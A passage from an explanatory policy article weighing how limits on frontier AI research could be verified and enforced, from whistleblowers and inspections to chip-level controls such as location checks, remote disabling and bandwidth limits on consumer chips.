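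Verification may be the weakest part of limits on research. Scher describes the eight-H100 clusters that were enough for half of Barnett's list as effectively undetectable, and inspectors cannot examine ideas. The paper lists 28 ways to check compliance, from embedded auditors to automated reading of company code. It rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the best hope against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent, because its members have the right to demand inspections at short notice but have never used it.

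The number of people to watch is manageable for now. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands are relevant to frontier research. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as they did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s through the International Science and Technology Center. Neither monitoring nor payment would do much about a new approach that a few people could develop on ordinary computers.

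A government could also use these powers against critics or rivals. Scher acknowledges this danger, noting that whistleblower channels carry little of it but that some other methods would need very careful design. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply will persuade only those who already expect superintelligence soon, since anyone else would see the treaty as accepting a certain loss of freedom to prevent a speculative one.

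Even imperfect restrictions can be useful, though. In the table above, most of the benefit comes from the first 90% of the reduction. A ban that companies obeyed and a few determined people broke would still keep a hardware threshold workable for many years, as long as no government broke it.

### What could replace the threshold

If the safe level falls to a chip or two, counting chips in a cluster stops being useful and each chip would need its own controls. Barnett proposes that new AI chips work only if they prove their location, with a check that the owner can't switch off. Article VII of the MIRI draft also allows for chips that inspectors can disable remotely. Scher discusses a more ambitious version, in which a chip could run only models on an approved list. The size of a cluster would then hardly matter, because a single chip in a basement would be subject to the same limits as one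 in a data centre.

New chips with secure controls may arrive too late. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take about four years to bring them into use, and they had seen little progress in the year after that estimate appeared. Over four years, threefold progress each year would lower the safe threshold from 16 to 0.2, which is within the range of household PCs. Less secure versions might be ready within months, but existing chips can't resist a determined government, and an owner can decline a software update. The closest commercial precedent is the copy protection on films and games, which Scher says has a poor record.

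Putting the same controls in home computers would bring back the intrusion that MIRI wants to avoid. A milder measure would limit how fast consumer chips can exchange data with one another. Like slow cables in a data centre, this would hinder training far more than other uses. People playing games or using chatbots would hardly notice it, but linking many PCs together to train a model would work poorly. The limit would not affect machines people already own, or prevent someone from training a model small enough for one chip.
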